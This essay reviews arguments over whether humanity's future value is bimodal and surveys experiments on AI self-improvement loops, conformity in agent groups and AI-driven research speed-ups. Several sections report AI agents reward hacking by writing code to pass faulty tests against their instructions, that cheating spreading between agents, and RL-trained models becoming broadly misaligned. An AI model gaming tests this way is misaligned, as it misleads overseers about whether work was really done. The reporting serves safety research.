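A peak near utopia could have its own cause if surviving civilizations tend to keep improving until they are nearly as good as possible. Bostrom suggested this in an email to Nick Beckstead about Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that smaller but lasting improvements might matter just as much. Bostrom replied that the concept of existential risk is more useful if likely scenarios fall into "two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He added that extinction is "quite dichotomous", and that many sufficiently good civilizations might "asymptote to the optimal track", meaning they get ever closer to the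 best possible course. But he conceded that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and that the outcome's value might vary with them.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) turns these remarks into a precise thesis, called Dichotomy, and argues against it. According to Dichotomy, the value that human-originating intelligent life adds to the universe is very strongly bimodal across possible futures, with one cluster near zero, another at some high value, and little probability between them. No action can move an outcome outside the two clusters. Dichotomy is therefore stronger than an ordinary forecast with two peaks, because a forecaster could expect two peaks and still think that people could choose something in between.

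Maxipok depends on that extra condition. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the average value of the future if people avoid it. If catastrophe has a value of zero and an action changes P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, the expected value of the future changes by

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the gain from extra safety, and the second is the gain from making surviving futures better. Under Dichotomy the second term is always small, so only safety matters. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioweapons from 1% to zero but permanently lower the value of civilization by 5%. If K₀ is 1, the first term is +0.01 and the second is −0.05. Someone following Maxipok would choose the world government even though it would do more harm than good.

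Counting peaks in value requires a scale, which can be defined using gambles. MacAskill (2025) compares futures by the risks worth taking to get them in *Better Futures*, an essay series he wrote partly with Moorhouse. A near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50% chance of the near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of the other. This fixes the scale for any one moral view, so a change of units can't create extra peaks as it did with log-odds. But people with different moral views would still put the same future at different points on the scale.

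### Convergence on the best future

If good civilizations approach the optimal track, the best future has a literal basin of attraction. MacAskill and Assadi interpret the idea to mean that any civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%. They compare this to an object near a planet, which either falls toward the planet or escapes its gravity. Beckstead agreed that a key question was whether advanced civilizations have a wide range of plausible equilibria or naturally converge on something close to the best.

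An immortal dictator who controlled the whole world would be a counterexample. The value of the future would depend on what the dictator wanted, and no competitor could force a change. The dictator might learn what is morally good and not care, or might refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

A more promising argument for convergence concerns how people spend great wealth. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln x + y/1,000, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on doing good. An extra unit spent on themselves adds about 1/x, while an extra unit spent on doing good adds 1/1,000, so once x reaches 1,000, they spend any further wealth on doing good. Someone with 2,000 units spends half of it this way, and someone with a million spends 99.9%. If people in the future are enormously rich, even those with only a weak wish to do good could therefore spend nearly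 all of their resources on it.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires don't fade with wealth either, such as the desire to live as long as possible. Competition for status could also absorb unlimited resources, because many people can want to be the richest person alive. And people who spend their wealth on moral aims may have the wrong aims, such as building endless temples to a favored god. The argument about wealth explains why moral aims might get most of the resources, but it doesn't include a force that pulls those aims toward one another, which a basin of attraction requires.

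### An upper limit on value

Many different futures could also end up near the top if value has an upper limit. Suppose the value of a future is tanh(W), where W is its total wellbeing in suitable units. A future with a W of 2 has 96% of the maximum value, and one with a W of 1,000 has practically all of it, so futures that differ 500-fold in wellbeing can be within four percentage points of each other in value. The curve represents a moral view about which gambles are worth taking, although it has the same shape as the one that turns log-odds into probabilities.

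That view has some intuitive support. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at any one time, with little suffering among animals or digital beings. Intuitively, it would not be worth giving up a guarantee of this future for a 0.1% chance of a better one, however good, and a 99.9% chance of extinction.

However, the limit would have to fall within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving futures to come near it, but high enough that the present world isn't already near it, or survival would add little. The pile-up would also disappear if the universe contained huge alien populations. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough stretch, so the value humanity adds would be nearly proportional to the wellbeing it creates.

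Bad futures create a further difficulty, because a hell ten times as large seems many times worse. If value has an upper limit but no lower one, futures could be spread across a huge range below zero instead of clustering. MacAskill and Assadi point out that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If common-sense utopia is already close to the upper limit, even a tiny chance that someone fills those systems with suffering would make the expected value of human survival negative, and maxipok would be bad advice.

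In *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also question whether common-sense utopia would be close to the best future. A civilization could be happy and free but lose most of its potential value by staying small, mistreating digital beings, misunderstanding wellbeing or dividing up space badly. They suggest treating value as a product of such factors, so a low score on any one makes the whole value low. Suppose there are four independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The resulting distribution has a single peak, at zero, with about 80% of futures below a tenth of the maximum value and only about one in 180 above half.

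### When only the best uses of resources count

That example has no upper peak because nobody in it is trying to reach the best future. Another argument for Dichotomy assumes that some people are trying. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most moral value from a given amount of resources "valorium". If valorium is vastly better than everything else people are likely to make, a civilization that devotes itself to valorium achieves an enormous amount of value, and any other achieves almost none by comparison. Their precise version requires other likely uses of resources with positive value to be, on average, less than a thousandth as efficient as the best uses.

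The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless doesn't show that the value of the future is all or nothing. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car either, yet General Motors reliably makes cars. The relevant comparison is with what future civilizations are likely to do, and there is little evidence on that. In one survey, more than half of people said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. On the other hand, sensations such as brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasure does too. In informal polls, most people also refused a 50% risk of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences,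 although fear of death may explain that.

MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right. A factor of two between a person's two most intense experiences is far smaller than a factor of a thousand, and human experience may be a poor guide to what evolution never had reason to produce.

### Divided futures

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, a civilization might devote only some of its resources to it, because different groups could control different parts of space and individuals could split their own spending. Suppose groups that produce valorium hold 30% of all star systems, and the others get a thousandth as much value from each system. The future then has 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.3007, or about 30%, of the maximum value. Since the valorium producers' share could be anything from 0% to 100%, the future could have anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of the maximum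 value.

The number of groups affects the shape of the distribution. Suppose each group holds an equal share of space and has an independent 50% chance of using it in the best way. With one group, the future is all or nothing. With two, there is a 50% chance that the future has half the maximum value. With ten, there is an 89% chance that it has between 30% and 70% of the maximum, and the distribution has a single peak in the middle. The peaks at zero and at the maximum could remain if the groups' choices were closely linked, for instance because they all relied on similar AI advisers.

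RSI could therefore affect the distribution of value by concentrating power. If a short lead proved decisive, as Ord warns it could, and gave one company or country control of everything, the future would resemble the case with one group, whatever the shape of the growth curve. If several groups kept pace with one another, middling values would be much more likely.

If value has an upper limit, division among groups might matter less, because a few well-used star systems could bring total value near the limit. This holds only if the other groups don't produce suffering. MacAskill and Assadi think division undermines Dichotomy in this case too, because some groups might produce suffering.

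### Averaging over uncertainty

Nobody knows whether civilizations converge, whether value has a limit or how good the best uses of resources are. In *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper published by the research organization Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi argue that someone unsure whether the distribution is dichotomous should average the possible distributions, which puts substantial probability in the middle. Suppose someone gives Dichotomy a 50% chance, with every outcome within ten percentage points of either end, and otherwise considers all values equally likely. The combined distribution still has two peaks, but 40% of the probability lies between 10% and 90% of the maximum value.

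The calculation changes if the stakes are higher under Dichotomy. Suppose the best future is worth 1,000 if Dichotomy is true and only 10 if it is false. On a shared scale, every future then falls in the bottom 1% if Dichotomy is false, and the combined distribution is all or nothing again. MacAskill and Assadi reply that philosophers disagree about how to compare value across moral views, and about whether such comparisons make sense at all. The same reasoning would give still more weight to views on which the best future is worth 100,000 or ten billion. Unless the probability of such views falls as fast as the stakes rise, the most extreme view always dominates, and the expected value may not even be finite.

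This argument is about beliefs. It gives people a reason to consider middling futures when they decide what to do, but it doesn't show that such futures can occur. If Dichotomy is true, almost no rerun of history would end in a middling future, however unsure people were beforehand.

### A weaker thesis and a future of compromise

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that the paper argues against a stronger form of Dichotomy than Maxipok needs. He pointed out that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be useful without always being right. He finds a weaker claim more plausible. Most changes that people could make permanent, and that would predictably move civilization away from the best outcomes, would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had, so they would count as existential catastrophes themselves. Cotton-Barratt accepts that there are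 exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

He presents this as an intuition, and how much of the disagreement it settles depends on the threshold below which a future counts as an existential catastrophe. MacAskill thinks the chance of surviving this century is above 80%, but that the average surviving future has less than 10% of the value of the best feasible one. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk to survival would add 2% of the best future's value (20% × 10%), and perfecting every surviving future would add 72% (80% × 90%). But if the threshold for catastrophe is 10% of the best future's value, many of the futures that MacAskill wants to improve are already existential catastrophes. The average also doesn't determine how value is distributed across surviving futures, since an average of 10%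 could mean that every one has a tenth of the maximum value, or that one in ten has all of it and the rest have none.

The essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* argues against expecting sharp peaks at the two extremes. Its author expects the future to remain a compromise between many parties, as the present is, and gives four main reasons:

- AI will probably improve gradually, and weaker systems will have changed the world, and on balance made it more resilient, before any system could permanently disempower humanity.
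- AI abilities are uneven, so a system could be a superhuman mathematician or scientist without being superhuman at everything else.
- Alignment is fairly likely to be easy, but people probably won't use it for hugely ambitious moral projects, such as having AI work out and carry out what humanity would want if it were wiser.
- People will find it easier to trade with AI systems than many expect.

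The essay is a short list with little supporting argument, and its reasons support different parts of the conclusion. Easy alignment would shrink the peak at bad outcomes, and modest ambitions would shrink the one near 100%. Gradual progress does less to make middling outcomes likely. In the earlier example where human control reinforced itself, a slower rise in AI capability let control recover, but the outcome was still at one extreme. Trade and compromise support a middling future more directly because they divide resources between parties with different aims, but they depend on no party becoming strong enough to take what it wants without trading.

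### What lock-in adds

A middling future would matter less if it didn't last. Someone might think that wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade eventually, and that only extinction is permanent. The LessWrong essay *Beyond Maxipok* treats the world as a dynamical system in which existential catastrophe, including extinction, is a basin that civilization never leaves. If everything else faded, present actions could affect the distant future only by changing the chance of entering that basin.

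MacAskill and Assadi answer that other states could be permanent too. They define lock-in as civilization entering a state, or that state's basin of attraction, and being extremely unlikely ever to leave. They think lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century. One route is an AGI system that enforces a constitution. It could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check itself against earlier versions, so its aims wouldn't drift as those of human institutions do. Another route is the settlement of space. Because stars are so far apart, a group that held one might be able to defend it against a much richer attacker, so the first division of territory could last indefinitely. Temporary power could also become permanent in stages. A dictator who was secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and AGI might arrive within that period.

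Lock-in makes an outcome permanent but doesn't limit the possible outcomes to two. A thermostat returns a room to whatever temperature someone has set after each disturbance. Similarly, an AI enforcer could preserve a good constitution, a terrible one or anything in between, and settled groups could hold any division of space. Each of these states would be stable, and which one lasted would depend on what people had decided beforehand.

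Lock-in could preserve a middling outcome in a system that was moving toward one of two extremes. In the first map of inherited misalignment, lines of AI systems could still be between the two end states after several generations. If people or AI systems then fixed the goals of all later generations, misalignment would stay at its intermediate level. RSI could make this more likely if it produced AI systems that could enforce permanent rules before misalignment reached either end state.

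## Experiments on self-improvement loops and groups of AI agents

The maps of inherited misalignment used invented numbers. Researchers can get real ones from experiments by starting the same AI system many times under the same conditions and checking whether the outcomes form one cluster or two. In the most relevant experiments, an AI system repeatedly improves its own work, or AI agents (systems that act with little human direction) influence one another in groups.

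### How self-improvement loops end

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers posted between 2024 and 2026. They classified the papers by what each loop improves and how closely people check it. They didn't classify them by outcome, so their classification doesn't show what percentage of loops plateau, degrade or keep improving. They describe examples of all three and find that the outcome depends largely on where the loop gets its feedback. Proof checkers are the most reliable source, followed by software tests, AI judges and the model's own confidence, in that order.

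Self-improvement loops often plateau when a model relies only on its own evaluations. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conclude in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that most autonomous loops saturate quickly. Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, levels off after a few rounds. Chen, Wang and Qu describe another experiment, in which models from three companies criticized their own work for ten rounds, and the amount that changed from round to round fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round made the changes larger again.

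Other loops make models worse. Models that train repeatedly on their own output lose the rarer parts of what they learned. In one study of reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers, the success rate on coding problems rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. The reward was based on testing whether the code worked, so faulty grading didn't cause the collapse.

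The loops that keep producing useful results usually have a program that scores every attempt. Google's AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms this way. It has found faster methods of matrix multiplication and better schedules for data centers, and Google has used them in its AI infrastructure.

However, a plateau in Self-Refine is weak evidence about RSI, because the model that suggests the changes stays the same throughout. A better answer in one round doesn't make the model better at finding improvements in the next. In Burtsev's terms, the feedback gain is close to zero by design. To measure the gain, researchers would have to give an earlier and a later version of the improving system the same starting point and budget, then compare what each produces.

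*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that of 26 studies claiming to have produced a better improvement procedure, only four tested that claim from identical starting points with matched budgets. Among 90 studies that described their own systems as RSI, only 22% ran the full loop at least twice and independently evaluated the results. Even two or three runs would be too few to tell whether outcomes form one group or two, so most of this literature can't show whether RSI makes outcomes bimodal.

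The audit also gives reasons to distrust a loop's own scores. In one study, a model's judge accepted more and more of the model's answers, while the model's accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to the robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

A-Evolve-Training, one of the systems in the survey, dealt with this problem itself. Over several weeks and four rounds, it ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model without human involvement. It proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched the runs and decided what to keep. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its external score stayed flat, and the system began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a change. It finished with 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry,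 and placed eighth out of about 4,000. This is much closer to RSI than rewriting an answer is, although people had set the goal and the range of possible changes. With only one successful run, we can't tell whether the system would have missed the faulty score in other runs and reached a different result.

### Drift over repeated rounds

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tracked changes in behavior as well as quality in *SAHOO*. They put Qwen3-8B, a small open model, through up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 tasks, divided equally among coding, mathematics and truthfulness. Their drift index combines changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern of the answers, and gives the most weight to meaning.

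| Task type | Quality at start | Quality at end | Mean cycles to converge | Mean drift index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.672 | 0.795 | 7.1 | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 8.9 | 0.330 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 10.4 | 0.354 |

Dividing the gain by the number of cycles gives about 0.017 per cycle for coding and 0.0025 for truthfulness. These averages are rough, partly because the paper gives two incompatible figures for the share of tasks that converged, 91.5% and 27.5%. They also don't show that improvement slowed. Sahoo and colleagues found that most of the valuable improvement came in the first few cycles, and that later gains came with more drift.

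The drift index rose early, then leveled off between the third and fifth cycles. This pattern resembles the second map of inherited misalignment, in which new errors and repairs balance at one end state. All 170 violations of the researchers' rules occurred on the truthfulness tasks, and 91 of them were fabrications.

But the experiment could hardly have found a second state, because the software stopped a run once its drift index passed a threshold of about 0.44. If drift reinforced itself beyond some border, as in the first map, the runs that crossed the border would have ended before anyone saw where they would settle. The rule is sensible for a safety system, but to look for bistability, researchers would have to let some runs continue past the threshold in a sealed environment, and start others with high drift to see whether they recover.

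### Two stable opinions in one group

The clearest measurement of bistability in AI comes from experiments on groups of agents, not on self-improvement. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) put 50 copies of a language model in a group and gave each copy one of two opposing opinions. At every step, they picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' opinions and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory and didn't see their own previous answer. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, with topics ranging from immigration policy to cats and dogs.

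They described the group by a number m, the share of agents who support opinion A minus the share who support B. It is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B and 0 if the group is evenly split. For almost all models and opinions, the chance that an agent chose A closely followed

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's bias toward A. If β is 0, agents choose at random. If β is large, a small majority sways almost everyone. When the group is split, agents lean toward A if h is positive and toward B if h is negative.

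On average, the group stops changing when m = tanh[β(m + h)]. The curve on the right is S-shaped, and its steepest slope is β. If β is 1 or less, the curve crosses the line of m only once, so there is only one stable state. With β at 0.8 and h at 0.1, for example, the group settles at a mild majority for A, with m at about 0.33. If β is above 1, there can be two stable states, provided that the bias isn't too strong. The limit on the size of h is

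h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

With β at 2, the limit is about 0.27. Solving the equation for four values of h gives these results:

| Bias toward A (h) | Stable values of m | Border between the basins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 and 0.96 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.93 and 0.97 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | −0.87 and 0.98 | −0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | None |

As the bias grows, the border moves toward the state the model is biased against, and at the limit the two meet and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation. The messaging service that needs two recommendations has the same structure, but here the researchers measured the response curve instead of assuming it.

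The group runs behaved as the equation predicts. With Google's Gemma 3 27B model and the opinions "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split always moved to the first opinion. When 70% of the agents started with the second opinion, some runs ended near full agreement on the first and others near full agreement on the second. When 90% started with the second, nearly all runs stayed there. The runs that started at 70% had the same model, prompt and initial split, so their two clusters of results meet the strict definition of a bimodal process.

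The same model always settled on renewable energy over fossil fuels, however many agents started on the other side. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, had only one stable state even for the gender opinions. Bistability therefore depended on both the model and the question. More than 60% of the opinion pairs were in the bistable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for the tested version of Gemini and about 30% for the tested version of ChatGPT. To check the formula, the researchers started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavored side, using 20 random pairs for each model. The formula correctly identified which groups stayed on that side and which recovered.

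### The test for hysteresis

To test whether a group's majority opinion depended on its history, De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. They started with 50 ordinary agents and 30 stubborn supporters of B, gradually replaced the stubborn agents with 30 stubborn supporters of A, and then reversed the process. The ordinary agents switched sides abruptly, but at a different mix of stubborn agents in each direction. Between these two switching points, the same mix could occur with a majority for either A or B, depending on the group's history.

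Tipping a group one way can take many more stubborn agents than tipping it back. Suppose β is 2, h is 0.1 and most of the group's 50 ordinary agents start out favoring A. By the researchers' formula, it takes 15 stubborn supporters of B to tip the group to B. If those 15 then leave, the group stays with B. Bringing it back takes only six stubborn supporters of A, because the model's bias toward A now helps.

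A further experiment makes it unlikely that the two curves differed because the sweep moved too quickly for the agents to keep up. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group discussing the gender opinions and later removed them, and the group kept its new opinion. When they did the same with 225 stubborn agents and the energy opinions, the group returned to its original view. For some pairs deep in the bistable region, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to change its opinion permanently.

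The experiments clearly show sudden jumps, bimodality and hysteresis, which are three of Gilmore's catastrophe flags. The evidence for inaccessible middle values is good but indirect. Runs ended near the extremes, and the measured response curve implies that the middle state is unstable, but nobody tried to hold a group there. Divergence is partly supported, since groups with stronger conformity have two states where others have one. However, this compares different models and questions, as in the survey on demobilization, and doesn't follow one group as its conformity rises. Testing for the remaining flags, including critical slowing down, would require measurements close to a tipping point, which this set-up could easily provide.

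The disfavored state is only metastable. In a group of 50, enough agents will eventually change their opinions at the same time by chance to move the group over the border and out of that state, but this can take an extremely long time.

"Misalignment" here means only that a group holds the opinion opposite to the one it would reach from an even split. If a model had a harmful bias, the "misaligned" state would be the better one. The agents could also reply only with an opinion, so they could not give reasons or check facts.

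### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a behavior that more obviously matters for safety. Reward hacking is getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents from six commercial models.

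When agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of four or 16 with a shared record of each member's code, which labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. The increase came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. After the first round, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

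Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated, possibly because even a rejected cheat demonstrates a method. Not every model was susceptible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. None of the code was labeled. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached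 only 12%.

This is good evidence of contagion, especially since the experiments with teams controlled what each agent saw. Bistability would require more. As with recommendations for the messaging service, it depends on whether the second or third cheat that an agent sees has more influence than the first. In one experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
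|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For every model, the first cheat an agent saw accounted for most of the rise in its cheating rate. Suppose each agent in a large team sees the latest code of three random teammates, the tests accept every cheat, and agents respond as gpt-4.1 did, with a rate of 90% after two cheats. The share of cheats would rise from 9% to 28%, 58%, 84% and 92% in successive rounds and settle at about 93%. A team in which everyone cheated at first would settle at the same level, so cheating that spreads this easily leads to one bad outcome rather than a split between good and bad ones.

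The unlabeled networks could behave differently, and the experiment stopped while cheating was still rising. Each of the 12 networks also began with one planted cheater. Starting some with mostly cheaters, then removing the planted agents, would show whether cheating ends up at the same level.

Later results give little sign of a lasting second state. When the networks moved to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% otherwise. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. The habit seems to have lasted about as long as the text stayed in the agents' context. Training on such text could make the habit last longer.

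Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which agents appear to have picked up undesired behavior from a message board. But the agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some of the apparent spread may only reflect such agents gathering there.

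### Abrupt changes during training

The agents in both group experiments had fixed weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Changes to the weights last longer and can pass to later models. One example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during RL became broadly misaligned. According to an online summary of that study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, scores on all the misalignment tests rose together once successful cheats exceeded 2% of attempts in a training step.

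Ordinary RL can produce a sudden rise like this without any bifurcation, even though it may look like a tipping point. Suppose a model initially cheats on one answer in 10,000, and each training step multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.1 because cheats earn more reward. Cheating stays below 1% for 48 steps, reaches 50% at step 97 and passes 99% at step 145. Someone who tested the model only every 200 steps would see almost no cheating at the start and cheating in almost every answer at the next test. The update rule never changes, and as long as cheating earns more reward, the only stable state is one in which the model always cheats.

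The same example shows why a trait that resists retraining isn't necessarily evidence of hysteresis. Suppose developers notice the problem at step 200 and change the rewards so that each step divides the odds by 1.1. The odds then retrace their path at the same speed as before, but cheating stays above 50% for another 103 steps, so the model could easily look stuck in a bad state. To test for hysteresis, researchers would have to train an honest copy and a cheating copy under the same rewards for long enough to see whether they converge. There is one stable state under those rewards if both copies end up honest or both end up cheating, and there are two if the copies stay apart however long the training lasts.

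*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures what drives such changes using the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to the covariance between the trait and success. In a small simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but traits that happened to correlate with quality still became more common, and traits that correlated with poor quality became rarer. In the cheating example, the covariance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are cheats, so the share changes very slowly when cheating is rare and fastest when half the answers are cheats.

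Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what the grader will reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In that model, even very rare reward-seeking comes to dominate if training covers enough different tasks, and a clear boundary separates the training conditions where it dominates from those where it doesn't. Bistability would require two stable outcomes under the same conditions, so this boundary isn't evidence of it.

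It is unclear how far this applies to real models. Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs that one model became more reward-seeking during training, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it.

A trait can have two stable levels only if it lowers the model's reward when it is rare and raises it when it is common. A fixed grader won't usually produce this pattern. A grader that changes along with the model might, because a model that favors some style of answer may also start to reward it. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) trained a small Qwen model for 600 steps on rewards it chose itself, in 60 runs, 30 for each of two ways of asking for the rating. Every run used the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order.

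The runs ended very differently. One model professed love for the universe, another became a Party loyalist and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Small random differences had clearly grown large, and the argument from RSI to bimodality depends on that kind of growth. But the results didn't fall into two groups. Zhong calls this a toy project, and some of the models might have kept changing with more training. Still, the results suggest that a loop that amplifies differences can lead to many outcomes as easily as to two.

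### From groups of agents to the world

De Marzo and colleagues' experiments show that a group of AI agents can have two stable states even when no individual agent has a memory, and that testing agents one at a time can miss this. The experiments don't involve RSI, since the agents never get better at anything. The two states are majority opinions, and neither corresponds to people keeping or losing control of AI, or to a good or bad future.

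One plausible link to RSI is that β rises with capability, since De Marzo and colleagues report that more capable models follow the majority more closely. With h fixed at 0.2, the disfavored state appears once β passes about 1.7. A group that already held its preferred opinion would stay there, because that state remains stable, but a temporary push could now tip it permanently into the disfavored state. If such groups did much of AI research, including checking one another's results, a mistaken consensus about whether a new model was safe could outlast whatever had caused it.

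Whether that could happen depends heavily on evidence from outside the group. An agent that can run a test or consult a person has a reason to hold its position when the others disagree, which would act like a stronger bias toward the correct answer in the equation. If that bias exceeds the limit h_c, only the correct state remains. The self-improvement loops that stalled when they relied on their own opinions also recovered with an outside check. The check has to be sound, however, because a faulty test let Vaid's agents benefit from cheating.

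Real groups would also be more varied than 50 copies of one model that can all see one another's opinions. Different models have different biases, and agents in separate companies might never see one another's work, so one part of the industry could settle on a mistake while another avoided it. The overall result would then fall between the two extremes, even if every group were bistable. The world as a whole would end up at one extreme or the other only if the groups were closely connected or depended on the same few models.

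## Measurements of AI's effect on AI research

Researchers can't rerun the AI industry's feedback loop as they can an experiment with 50 agents, so they have to estimate its strength by combining data on staff, chips, spending and model scores. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues combine these data and find that the loop is probably still too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

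### Three numbers and a threshold

The calculation uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. Suppose 1% more fertilizer gives a farmer 0.3% more wheat, and 1% more wheat lets the farmer buy 2% more fertilizer. An extra 1% of fertilizer then leads to a further 0.3 × 2, or 0.6%, which leads to a further 0.36%, and the gains shrink toward zero. If the elasticities multiplied to more than 1, each gain would be larger than the last.

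For AI research, the loop has three parts:

- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Efficiency is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model to a given standard.
- The research response is how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
- The capability response is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithmic efficiency rises.

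If the product of the three factors is more than 1, progress accelerates even if companies hire nobody and buy no more chips. This product has the same role as Burtsev's recursive reproduction number.

When growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at leading companies and the supply of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

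The capability response comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more points, or about 6.5 points per unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect.

One more ECI point requires about 15% more efficiency, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. With a return of 1, that takes about 15% more research effort. So if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive, each one-point gain is enough to produce the next. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

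Nobody has measured the research response directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold. Multiplying the three inputs, with logarithms for the percentages, gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

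### How much the estimate depends on guesses

The 9% is based on a poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller than respondents reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question the staff answered and how long they spent on it. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring, and they reported median gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and 3 times in its speed. People who finish a task three times as fast may therefore produce much less than three times the value.

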